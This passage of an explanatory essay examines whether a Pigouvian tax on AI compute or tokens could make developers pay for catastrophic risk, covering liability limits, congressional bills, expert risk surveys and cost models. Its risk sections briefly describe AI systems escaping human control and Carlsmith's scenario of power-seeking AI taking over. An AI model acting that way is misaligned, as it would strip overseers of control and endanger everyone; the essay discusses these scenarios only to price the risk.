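# Can a tax on AI compute or inference make developers pay for catastrophic risk?

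## What a risk levy is and the problem it would correct

A corrective tax makes people and companies pay for the harm their activities do to others. The English economist Arthur Pigou argued for such taxes in 1920, using factory smoke as one example, and economists often call them Pigouvian taxes. Carbon taxes rest on the same reasoning. A risk levy would extend it to artificial intelligence by charging for the computing power that goes into AI models. The charge would be high enough to make developers take account of a small chance of a very large disaster. A handful of writers have proposed such a levy since 2023. Its purpose is to put a price on catastrophic risk, and any revenue is a by-product.

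The harm is an external cost, or externality, which means that it falls on people who neither take part in the activity nor are paid to bear it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the textbook account. A producer who does not bear the full cost of a product sells it too cheaply, so buyers buy too much of it, and the market does not correct the excess. A tax equal to the missing cost makes the producer bear the full cost.

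### A factory and a fishery

Suppose a dye factory operates upstream of a fishery. When the factory makes q tonnes a week, one more tonne adds 80 − q dollars to its profit, because each extra tonne costs more to make than the last. Each tonne also kills $30 worth of fish, but the fishery has no say in the factory's output and gets no payment for the loss. The factory therefore makes 80 tonnes a week, the point at which another tonne would add no profit. Every tonne beyond the fiftieth earns the factory less than the $30 it costs the fishery, so those tonnes reduce the two businesses' combined profit.

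A tax of $30 on each tonne lowers the profit on one more tonne to 50 − q dollars, so the factory stops at 50 tonnes. It gives up $450 of profit on the 30 tonnes it no longer makes, but the fishery keeps $900 worth of fish, so the net gain is $450 a week.

The tax aims to reduce pollution rather than eliminate it. The factory still emits fifty tonnes, which kill $1,500 worth of fish, because each of those tonnes earns more than it destroys. Giving the $1,500 in tax revenue to the fishery may be fair, but it doesn't affect the factory's decision, which depends only on what the factory pays. The right tax rate is the marginal external cost, meaning the harm from one more tonne. In this example it equals the average harm per tonne, but in most real cases the two differ.

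What the government taxes also affects whether the factory prevents the damage. Suppose a filter costing $10 a tonne would stop all of it. If the government taxed dead fish, the factory would buy the filter, save $20 a tonne and make 70 tonnes of clean dye. The factory would have no reason to buy the filter under a tax on dye, because it would owe $30 a tonne either way.

### Compute, tokens and catastrophe

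The usual candidate for the tax base, or the quantity taxed, in AI is compute, the computing work that goes into making or running a model. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, and the largest models take more than 10^25 of them to make. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers against huge amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Faivre and Cen. AI companies usually bill their business customers by the token. A levy could therefore fall on chips, training, or inference, and be charged by the FLOP or by the token.

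Catastrophic risk means a small probability of a very large loss: mass death, loss of human control over AI, or economic damage in the trillions of dollars. Faivre and Cen list it as one of eight kinds of external cost from AI, along with higher electricity and water bills, lost jobs, pollution, misinformation, discrimination, loss of privacy and cyberattacks. Their two main cases of catastrophic risk are AI systems that escape human control and severe misuse, such as making biological weapons. A tax authority could at least begin to measure most of the other harms, because they occur steadily and leave some record, but it would have no such record of a global catastrophe before one happened.

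Faivre and Cen add that the possibility of catastrophe already harms society through fear and the response to fear. This seems a weak basis for a tax, because alarm depends on publicity at least as much as on danger, and they observe that developers can gain from boasting about how powerful their models are. A stronger basis is the expected loss, the probability of the disaster multiplied by its size, which exists whether or not anyone is afraid.

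### Why developers do not already pay

The fishery could sue. Courts in most countries make people pay for damage they cause, and a company that expects to pay has reason to be careful. This incentive fails with a catastrophe, because the damage can exceed everything the company owns. Lawyers and economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because nobody can collect a judgment from a defendant who lacks the money.

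Suppose an AI company worth $1.75 trillion were fully liable for a disaster that did $5 trillion of damage. If a court could seize the whole company at that value, victims would get 35 cents for each dollar they had lost. They would actually get far less, because a company's share price reflects the profits investors expect, and few investors would expect any after such a disaster. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares.

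The effect on precaution comes well before any disaster. Say, purely for illustration, that the chance of the $5 trillion loss is one in a thousand and that a safety measure costing $3 billion would remove it. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the measure is worth buying. But the company can lose at most $1.75 trillion, which makes its own expected loss $1.75 billion, and by that reckoning the measure is a waste of money. The gap widens as the disaster grows. At the far end, where the disaster kills most of the possible plaintiffs or brings down the courts, the threat of a lawsuit counts for nothing at all. (Compulsory insurance and stricter liability rules are other attempts on the same gap.)

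The people who run AI companies would bear only a small part of the harm from a global disaster, even though they would die in it along with everyone else. The danger to themselves surely makes them more careful than the owners of the dye factory, but an executive who also weighs the danger to family and friends is still counting only a few dozen people out of eight billion.

Competition weakens the motive further. A developer that spends six months on extra tests bears the whole cost of the delay and loses customers to its rivals, while the lower risk benefits everybody, including those rivals. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about the AI laboratory DeepMind, said in a June 2026 interview on the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast (*The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*) that Google could quit the race tomorrow and "we still get lots of AI progress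 the day after that". On this view, only governments can slow all the developers, and probably only the United States and China acting together.

That goes a little too far. If the danger lies in particular systems, a developer that makes its own system safe removes part of the risk, whatever its rivals do. But it receives only a small share of the benefit, so the risk is still an external cost. A levy on all developers would at least keep the careful ones from bearing the cost of delay alone.

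### The benefits that outsiders receive

Pigou's rule also implies that an activity should get a subsidy, or negative tax, if it benefits outsiders who don't pay for it. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) that compute may be such an activity. Firms that make chips and train models learn as they go, and other firms pick up some of what they learn. Computing also resembles steam power and electricity, because its makers do not collect the full value of the inventions other people build on it. Albrecht acknowledges that this is uncertain, since the learning in chips may stay inside Nvidia, the leading designer, in which case it is no external benefit. Albrecht distrusts externality arguments in general, including those that say AI is "wonderful or going to kill us", and concludes only that the case for a tax is not obvious.

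The objection is valid within limits, and it changes the correct tax to the marginal external harm minus the marginal external benefit. If one more unit of compute adds $3 of expected harm and $1 of benefit that the developer isn't paid for, the tax should be $2. If the benefit is $4 instead, the government should pay a $1 subsidy.

Only the benefits of AI that market prices don't capture belong in that sum, though. When a drug company rents compute to find a medicine, it pays for the compute, and patients or their insurers pay for the medicine, so only the value beyond those payments counts as external. The harm and the benefit may also come from different machines. Weather forecasting and fraud detection use plenty of chips and pose no threat to human control, while the danger may come from a few training runs by frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that train the most capable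 models of their time. Unlike a flat tax on all compute, a charge on frontier work alone would leave forecasting and fraud detection untaxed, and the government could still subsidise chips or basic research separately if the spillovers turned out to be large.

Albrecht's other main argument comes from tax theory. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government does better to tax what people consume than the inputs firms use to produce it. Compute is an input to almost everything, so taxing it raises costs throughout the supply chain. This is a strong argument against taxing compute for general revenue, but a much weaker one against a risk levy, because the basic result assumes that production does no unpriced harm. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) includes among the standard lessons of tax theory that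 governments should not tax the normal return on capital and that they should tax negative externalities.

### Correcting harm and raising money

Governments may want to tax AI for reasons unrelated to its dangers, and most of the American debate in 2026 has been about those reasons. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described the plans in Congress that June as ways to spread the wealth of the AI boom. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) covers options ranging from a water fee for data centers to a tax on layoffs. Some are meant to change behaviour as well as raise money, but none of the 34 mentions catastrophic risk in its name.

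The bill that most resembles a risk levy is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a tax on AI tokens that Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in the U.S. Congress on August 6, 2026. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) explains that major AI companies would owe 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is greater, when unemployment is 5% or less. Above that level, the rates would rise with unemployment. The money would create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Writing in The American Prospect, Casar also gives the tax a corrective aim, which is to slow job losses. But the rate does not depend on how dangerous a model is, so a company would pay the same percentage on a model that could help design a pathogen as on one that could not.

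Other plans in Congress have similar aims. Osmonbekov lists Senator Ron Wyden's excise tax connected with data centers, Senator Elizabeth Warren's call for a tax based partly on the centers' energy use, and Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would give the public stock in those companies. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act puts a price on "computational processing", but Leahey (2026) points out that the bill defines the unit as 10 kilobytes of binary data, which is a quantity of data rather than of arithmetic.

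A tax can also be called Pigouvian without being aimed at catastrophic risk. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) proposes a Pigouvian rule that taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidises it when they rise. This may be a sensible remedy for lost wages, but it could increase the risk of catastrophe, because the government would subsidise AI when it was advancing fast and wages were rising.

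Academic work on AI taxation also mostly leaves this subject alone. In a footnote on their first page, Korinek and Lockwood say that they treat taxes as a way to raise revenue and do not analyse their use against external costs such as existential risk. That is a reasonable limit for a paper, but applying its conclusions to the debate about risk would be a mistake. A later version, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, advises governments to exempt AI development from any compute tax, and business customers from a token tax, to avoid discouraging investment. This is standard advice for raising revenue, but a risk levy would have to do the opposite, because its purpose is to charge for frontier development.

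Raising revenue and correcting harm can also require different tax rates. The dye factory makes 80 − t tonnes when the tax is t dollars a tonne. Revenue is therefore t × (80 − t), which peaks at $1,600 when the tax is $40 a tonne. If the harm is $30 a tonne, the corrective tax is also $30 and raises $1,500, only $100 less than the maximum. If the harm is $75 a tonne, the corrective tax is $75, the factory makes five tonnes, and revenue falls to $375. A government that kept the tax at $40 to raise more money would let the factory make 40 tonnes and kill $3,000 worth of fish. If the harm were above $80 a tonne, the corrective tax would close the factory and raise nothing.

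So the worse the danger, the less money a proper risk levy is likely to raise, and the less suitable it is for funding a jobs program. Korinek and Lockwood note that taxes on external costs can raise only limited revenue. Critics of compute taxes often make the same point as an objection, and it is a valid one against a tax meant to replace payroll taxes, but not against a risk levy.

Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax bills by simple majority through budget reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster, whereas most other regulation needs a supermajority in the Senate. This gives a levy a practical advantage over a licensing law. But Senate rules exclude from reconciliation any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy purpose, and a tax meant to stop an activity and collect almost nothing could be challenged on that ground.

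A middle course is to spend a modest tax on oversight. Faivre and Cen report that federal appropriations for 2026 set aside up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. Even a very small levy on the industry could multiply that. The added oversight might well reduce risk, but it would do so through inspections rather than through the price the tax imposes on developers.

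### Proposals aimed at risk

Only a few proposals to tax AI have been motivated by catastrophic risk. An early one, made in the spring of 2023 shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, was to tax each call that a program makes to a language model, in order to discourage dangerous experiments. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that most uses of an existing model are cheap and fairly harmless, and that a fixed charge per call would push firms toward fewer calls to more powerful models. He preferred a tax on training runs that rises faster than their size. If the tax grew with the square of the compute, for example, the developer of a run ten times as large would owe a hundred times as much. Developers of small models for everyday use would then pay almost nothing.

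A team at an AI governance hackathon worked out a more exact version that year and called it a data tax. The tax equals the number of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the bytes of training data times a fixed rate, minus an allowance so that small projects owe nothing. A developer who trains an existing model further pays the resulting increase in the tax. In the team's example, which sets the allowance at zero, the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text is $1 billion. At the same rate, the tax on a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images is 73 cents. Despite its name, the data tax is close to a compute tax, because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data.

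The team chose the billion-dollar bill first and worked back to the rate. By their own calculation, the bill was 200 times the cost of the training run, which makes it a deterrent, close to a ban. The proposal does not estimate the harm, so it is unclear whether the charge is also a correct price. Mowshowitz gave no rate.

The idea reached the foreign-policy mainstream in February 2026, when "The AI Trilemma", a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Mallaby and Sebastian Elbaum, both of the Council on Foreign Relations, proposed a "risk tax". Asked how to regulate AI in the Council on Foreign Relations interview four months later, Mallaby described a compulsory federal authority rather than a tax. The authority would test frontier models before release, much as regulators approve aircraft and drugs.

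### The case in five premises

The argument for a risk levy needs all of the following to be true, at least roughly.

1. Developers do not already pay for the risk. If lawsuits, insurance or fear for their own lives made them bear the whole expected loss, a tax would charge them for it twice.
2. Someone can estimate the risk well enough to set a rate. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm "inherently speculative". A rate far below the true cost changes little, and one far above it stops work worth having.
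3. Compute tracks the danger. If a small, careless training run can be worse than a large, careful one, then a tax on compute is a tax on dye when the trouble is dead fish.
4. A higher price makes conduct safer. Faivre and Cen expect taxed firms to do less of the activity, switch to a less harmful substitute or pass the cost on to customers. Spending more on safety is a different response, and a tax on compute does not reward it directly.
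5. The activity stays within the tax's reach. Training needs large clusters of chips, which Mallaby calls "massive, visible, and regulatable", but a cluster can be all of those things in a country that does not charge the tax.

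## Estimating the expected cost of an AI catastrophe

Expected loss is probability times damage, so it is easy to calculate once both numbers are known. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive, and count each death as a loss of $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. Eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, and 1% of that is $800 trillion, about seven years of the world's output. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $80 billion, less than Apple earns in a year.

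Both probabilities have serious defenders. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, the middle 90% of nonzero estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

### Surveys and forecasts

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the AI experts on its standing panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In the resulting report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. The figures for 2050 are 1% and 5%, and for 2030 they are 0.08% and 1%. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. Some systems already work alone for hours, which doesn't fit that description well, so a regulator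 in late 2026 has more reason to start from the higher numbers.

The gap between the two scenarios may be more useful to a tax authority than either figure alone. A levy would slow AI progress rather than stop it, so it should charge only for the harm that faster progress adds. Raising the probability of a disaster that kills at least 800 million people by eight percentage points adds at least 64 million expected deaths. But the institute did not ask about a levy, and a world with slow progress might be safer for reasons other than the slower pace.

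Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) got much more alarming estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revise their ratings. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for the five years to late 2030. The panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody adds new safeguards. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities (confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). Five risks stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards.

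"Catastrophe" meant something much smaller here, though. It included more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss above $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause, or a civilisation-scale loss of something intangible such as democratic norms. The five risks that stayed above 10% include environmental harm and unemployment, which a risk levy isn't meant to price. The categories also overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some outcomes twice. Saeri and colleagues say that the numbers "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

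Definitions explain only part of the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a lesser event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. That implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2031, counting every kind of AI accident and attack. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability for dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. The estimates evidently depend a great deal on who sits on the panel and how the organisers word the question.

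The best-known older figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The survey asked some of them for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts randomly assigned several wordings of the question to test whether the phrasing mattered, and its *FAQ* gives medians of 5% or 10% for all of them.

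The gap between the median and the mean makes it hard to set a tax, because using the mean produces a levy three times as high. The mean is the right figure for calculating expected cost if officials treat every respondent as equally likely to be right. A minority of very worried researchers accounts for most of the difference, and using the median ignores how worried they are.

Some other estimates deserve little weight. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of about 50%, which mostly reflects who chooses to attend such events. An Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10%, reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), is one person's view, though that person works for a company the levy would charge. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241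 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. It warns that these are not independent judgments, since the models probably repeat the published surveys.

### Building the probability from parts

An analyst can estimate the probability of a disaster by breaking it into steps and estimating each one. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for a takeover by power-seeking AI before 2070. He estimated a 65% chance that the necessary systems would become feasible by then, an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them, and a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to make than dangerous ones that look attractive. He then estimated a 65% chance that some of those systems would seek power in harmful ways once in use, a 40% chance that this would grow until humanity lost control, and a 95% chance that the loss of control would be an existential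 catastrophe. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the estimates gives about 5%, a total Carlsmith later raised to above 10%.

A tree like this shows where people disagree, but their final estimates can still differ widely. Changing just the two 40% steps to 20% gives an overall probability of 1.3%, while changing them to 70% gives almost 16%.

Models of misuse are better supported because they can start from crimes that already happen. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the harm from a type of cyberattack without AI, then adjusts each factor for what AI can do, using AI's scores on hacking tests as a guide. Suppose 100 gangs each make ten attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The annual loss is $100 million. If AI raises the number of gangs to 150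 and the success rate to 8%, the loss rises to $240 million, $140 million of it due to AI. The paper's model links such factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which, and draws thousands of random values to estimate how uncertain the total is.

Setting a corrective tax requires a figure like that added $140 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts produced a cruder version for all reported cybercrime in the United States. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These losses are large, but they are ordinary and recur every year, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of a single attack that brings down a power grid for a month.

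In 2025 the same institute asked biosecurity experts how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. At $10 million a life, the extra 1.2 percentage points come to at least $12 billion a year. The experts expected controls on the models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA to bring the risk back down to 0.4%, which is 0.1 points above the starting level and comes to about $1 billion a year. The expected loss therefore depends on the safeguards as much as on the model, and an authority that set the tax by the model alone could be wrong by a factor of twelve.

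### Why the estimates are so far apart

Weather forecasters can test their 30% forecasts by checking whether it rains on about 300 of every 1,000 days that receive one. Nobody can test a forecast of AI catastrophe this way. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1% a century and another at 10%, spread evenly over time. The first estimate implies a 99.9% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies about 99%, so ten such years would provide almost no evidence about which expert is right. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will survive to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

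In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) uses a die to separate randomness from ignorance. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star and as many as four could, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 2/3. An estimate of 1/3, based on the three sides you have seen, leaves out that range. You could roll a real die many times to learn the odds, but AI catastrophe has no repeated trials to observe, and most of the uncertainty about it is ignorance.

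Two experts can therefore give the same probability while knowing very different amounts. Lohn considers an estimate of 25%. One expert might have strong evidence, with 25% of its weight for catastrophe and 75% against. Another might have a 0.1% weight of evidence for it, 0.3% against, and no idea about the remaining 99.6%. Both would enter the tax formula as 25%. But I expect the two estimates to diverge, because a single good experiment could change the second one a lot. A tax based on such an estimate needs a rate that officials can revise quickly.

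Debate has done little to close the gap between the camps. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes how 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the risk discussed it together. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. Part of the disagreement was about timing. The groups were much closer on the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, which they put at 40% and 30% respectively. They differed most over the next few years, the period that matters to an authority taxing compute.

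*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in its experts' forecasts on all subjects came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Picking the right expert would therefore still leave a wide range of estimates.

### What a life is worth in the sum

The $10 million in these calculations is the value of a statistical life. Economists usually estimate it from how much money people accept to take small risks of death. Suppose a job pays $1,000 a year more than a similar safe job and carries an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death each year. Ten thousand workers in the risky job together earn an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies. A regulator can use the figure to compare the cost of a guardrail with the deaths it prevents, but it doesn't mean that anyone would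 sell their life for $10 million.

The method works less well when the risk is large. By the same arithmetic, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, more than most Americans earn in a year, and $5 million to avoid a 50% chance, more than almost anyone has. The value placed on a life also depends on income, since poorer people can pay less for safety. Applying the American figure to all eight billion people gives a total larger than the world's inhabitants could pay, but with a lower figure for poor countries, the levy would count deaths there for less. A national government might count only its own citizens. For the United States alone, a 1% chance of losing all 340 million people comes to $34 trillion.

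### Jones's calculation

The economist Charles Jones turned these ingredients into a budget. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3% and cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity. If people accepted that, a comparable effort against a comparable risk from AI may be reasonable. The calculation takes it for granted that AI will go ahead and asks what share of income to spend on making it safer. In simplified form the answer is

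s ≈ φ × δ × V − 1/(ξ × T)

where s is the share of GDP to spend each year. The inputs are as follows.

- δ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, 1% over the coming decade.
- φ is the part of that risk that money could ever remove, one half.
- V is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption. Jones divides $10 million by $56,000, the average American's annual consumption, and gets about 180. The danger arrives after ten years, when a 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40, and discounting at 1% a year trims the figure again, to about 120.
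- ξ is the effectiveness of spending. A whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk.
- T is the number of years before the danger arrives, ten.

The first term is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6, and the second is 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2. The difference is 0.4, or 40% of GDP. The shortcut is inaccurate for a share this large, because each extra dollar spent removes less risk than the last and is a greater sacrifice. The full equation gives 15.8%. Jones then changes one input at a time.

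| Input changed | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Starting risk 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs, including a starting risk between zero and 2%, and placed no value on future generations. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk was worthwhile in 65% of them, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33%, the best amount was zero because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 86.5% of simulations.

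The baseline result is hard to reconcile with its own inputs, however. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 a person at $56,000 a year. By Jones's figures, this lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to mix its units. It measures spending against ten years of income but the value of life against one, which overstates the benefit of safety spending relative to its cost by a factor of ten. With both measured in years of income, the baseline inputs justify no spending, and the 65% would also fall considerably. The broader argument still holds if the risk is greater. With the AI researchers' median of 5% instead of 1%, the corrected equation still gives optimal spending of about 8% of GDP a year.

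A spending budget also can't be used as a tax rate. If money can't reduce the risk, the best budget under Jones's formula is zero, but the expected loss doesn't shrink. A corrective tax should then stay high, because the only protection left is to do less of the dangerous activity. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to fund safety research, but leaves the question open.

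### Counting people who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Jones accounts for this cautiously, by adding one generation the size of today's population and valuing each member's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This roughly triples the value at stake and nearly doubles the recommended spending, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With consistent units, the addition matters more because it raises recommended spending from zero to about 5% of GDP.

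Writers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill point out that trillions of people might live in the future. If counting them made the stake a million times larger, a levy on the full expected loss would also rise a millionfold. In a spending model, income limits the increase, though under Jones's equation people would still give up more than 95% of what they earn. Whoever chooses the number of future people and the discount rate can therefore get any levy they want. Existing law offers little help, because regulators normally use the value of a statistical life for people who are alive or soon will be. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments can justify spending large sums to prevent catastrophe by counting only the living, without settling how to value future people. That seems the safer basis for a tax, which needs support from people who disagree about what we owe future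 generations.

### When the worst cases decide the answer

A difficulty remains even if everyone agrees on whom to count. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman described it in 2009 for climate change and called it the dismal theorem.

Weitzman starts from the usual assumption that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer you are. In the standard formula, that harm grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. He also assumes that future growth follows a bell curve whose width people must estimate from limited data. Allowing for uncertainty about the width gives the curve fat tails, so very bad outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. Harm then grows faster than probability shrinks, and the sum of harm times probability over all outcomes is infinite. This implies that society should be willing to give up almost anything now for a little more security later. More data would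 thin the tails, but no finite amount would remove the problem. To get a usable answer, Weitzman had to set a minimum level of consumption, and the answer depended on the level he chose.

In a simple hypothetical case, each disaster is ten times as costly as the next smaller one but only a fifth as likely.

| Loss | Probability | Contribution to expected loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
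| $100 billion | 2% | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.4% | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.08% | $8 billion | $15 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.016% | $16 billion | $31 billion |
| $1 quadrillion | 0.0032% | $32 billion | $63 billion |
| $10 quadrillion | 0.00064% | $64 billion | $127 billion |

Using the same probabilities, an analyst who ends the table at a $1 trillion loss reports an expected loss of $7 billion, and one who extends it to $10 quadrillion reports $127 billion. Wherever the table ends, about half of the total comes from the last row, which has the least evidence.

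The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat and the pain of poverty is unlimited. If either assumption is slightly weaker, the expected cost is finite. A society that felt unlimited pain from poverty would spend nearly all its income to remove even a tiny chance of ruin from an asteroid or a particle accelerator, and no society does. Nordhaus added that people can learn over time and change course before the worst happens.

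The first part of this reply applies fairly well to AI. If only people alive today count, the loss from deaths is at most $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss cannot be infinite. But that limit is so high that the estimate still depends mainly on the cutoff, as the table shows. The argument about learning in time is weaker for AI, because temperatures rise over decades, while an AI system that escaped control might leave no chance to correct the mistake. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters, however, expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, the tail is thinner than it looks.

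A finance ministry could deal with this by publishing its cutoff along with its rate. The cutoff would be a political choice, but people could argue about it openly.

### Pricing dangerous pathogen research

The closest precedent for charging people for the expected cost of a catastrophe they might cause comes from biology. In 2012 researchers published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work would help surveillance and vaccines, but critics feared that a leak, or someone copying the method, could start a pandemic. The American government suspended funding for such experiments and commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to weigh the risks and benefits. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only qualitatively.

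*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes a way round that mismatch, which is to convert only the risk into money and add it to the cost of the grant. If an experiment costs $1 million to run and its expected harm is $3 million, reviewers would treat it as a $4 million project and ask, as they do with any grant, whether the science is worth it. Nobody would have to put a dollar value on the benefits, and laboratories would have a reason to look for safer methods. The goal, which *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) had already set out, is to end the hidden subsidy that risky research receives when the public bears the risk without compensation.

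They offer two ways to estimate the price. Under the first, the law would make laboratories liable for any accident, even without negligence, and require them to insure against it. Insurers would have a reason to estimate the risk accurately because they lose money when they get it wrong. The insurance has to be compulsory because a university could never pay for a pandemic itself. Insurers couldn't pay for the worst pandemics either, so the law would need to cap liability, as American law does for nuclear power. The public would still carry the risk above the cap.

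Under the second approach, a public body would commission an estimate of expected deaths, convert it into dollars using the value of a statistical life, and charge the laboratory that amount in advance. This also covers misuse. If terrorists learned a technique from a published paper, a court would struggle to trace the deaths to the laboratory, but an assessor can charge for that risk beforehand. The 2016 paper suggests paying the money to the public health and disaster agencies that would bear the cost of an outbreak. The weakness is political pressure to set the charge too low, since an official assessor, unlike an insurer, loses nothing by doing so.

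Farquhar and colleagues anticipate several objections. A charge would reduce how much research a fixed budget can buy, so they would raise the budget to match, which would shift money towards safer work without cutting science. Laboratories might hide accidents if reporting them raised their bills, so the assessor could ignore recent accidents when setting the price. To limit paperwork, the scheme could begin with only the suspended experiments and set one price for each broad category.

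Neither paper gives a price for an actual experiment, which would probably have been hard because estimates of the risk differed so widely at the time. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that one laboratory doing this work for a year would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. At $10 million a life, the charge would be between $20 billion and $14 trillion, which amounts to a ban. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, replied that such an accident was likely to happen less than once in 33 billion years. On that estimate, even a pandemic that killed 1.4 billion people would add only about $400,000 to the annual bill, too little to stop the work.

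These experts were arguing about a virus, and their field has records of laboratory accidents and established models of how disease spreads. An assessor of AI would have less to go on. The proposal also relies on risks being easier to estimate than benefits, but the reverse may be true for AI, since a developer can at least see what customers pay. Under the pathogen scheme, it is clear who owes the charge because each grant pays for a particular experiment, whereas an estimate of the total danger from AI would still have to be divided among developers and their machines.

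## From a total expected loss to a charge per unit of compute

Suppose everyone agreed that AI had a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $50 billion, but a tax authority still couldn't set a rate. A corrective tax equals the harm from one more unit of the activity, and the $50 billion is the expected harm from all units combined.

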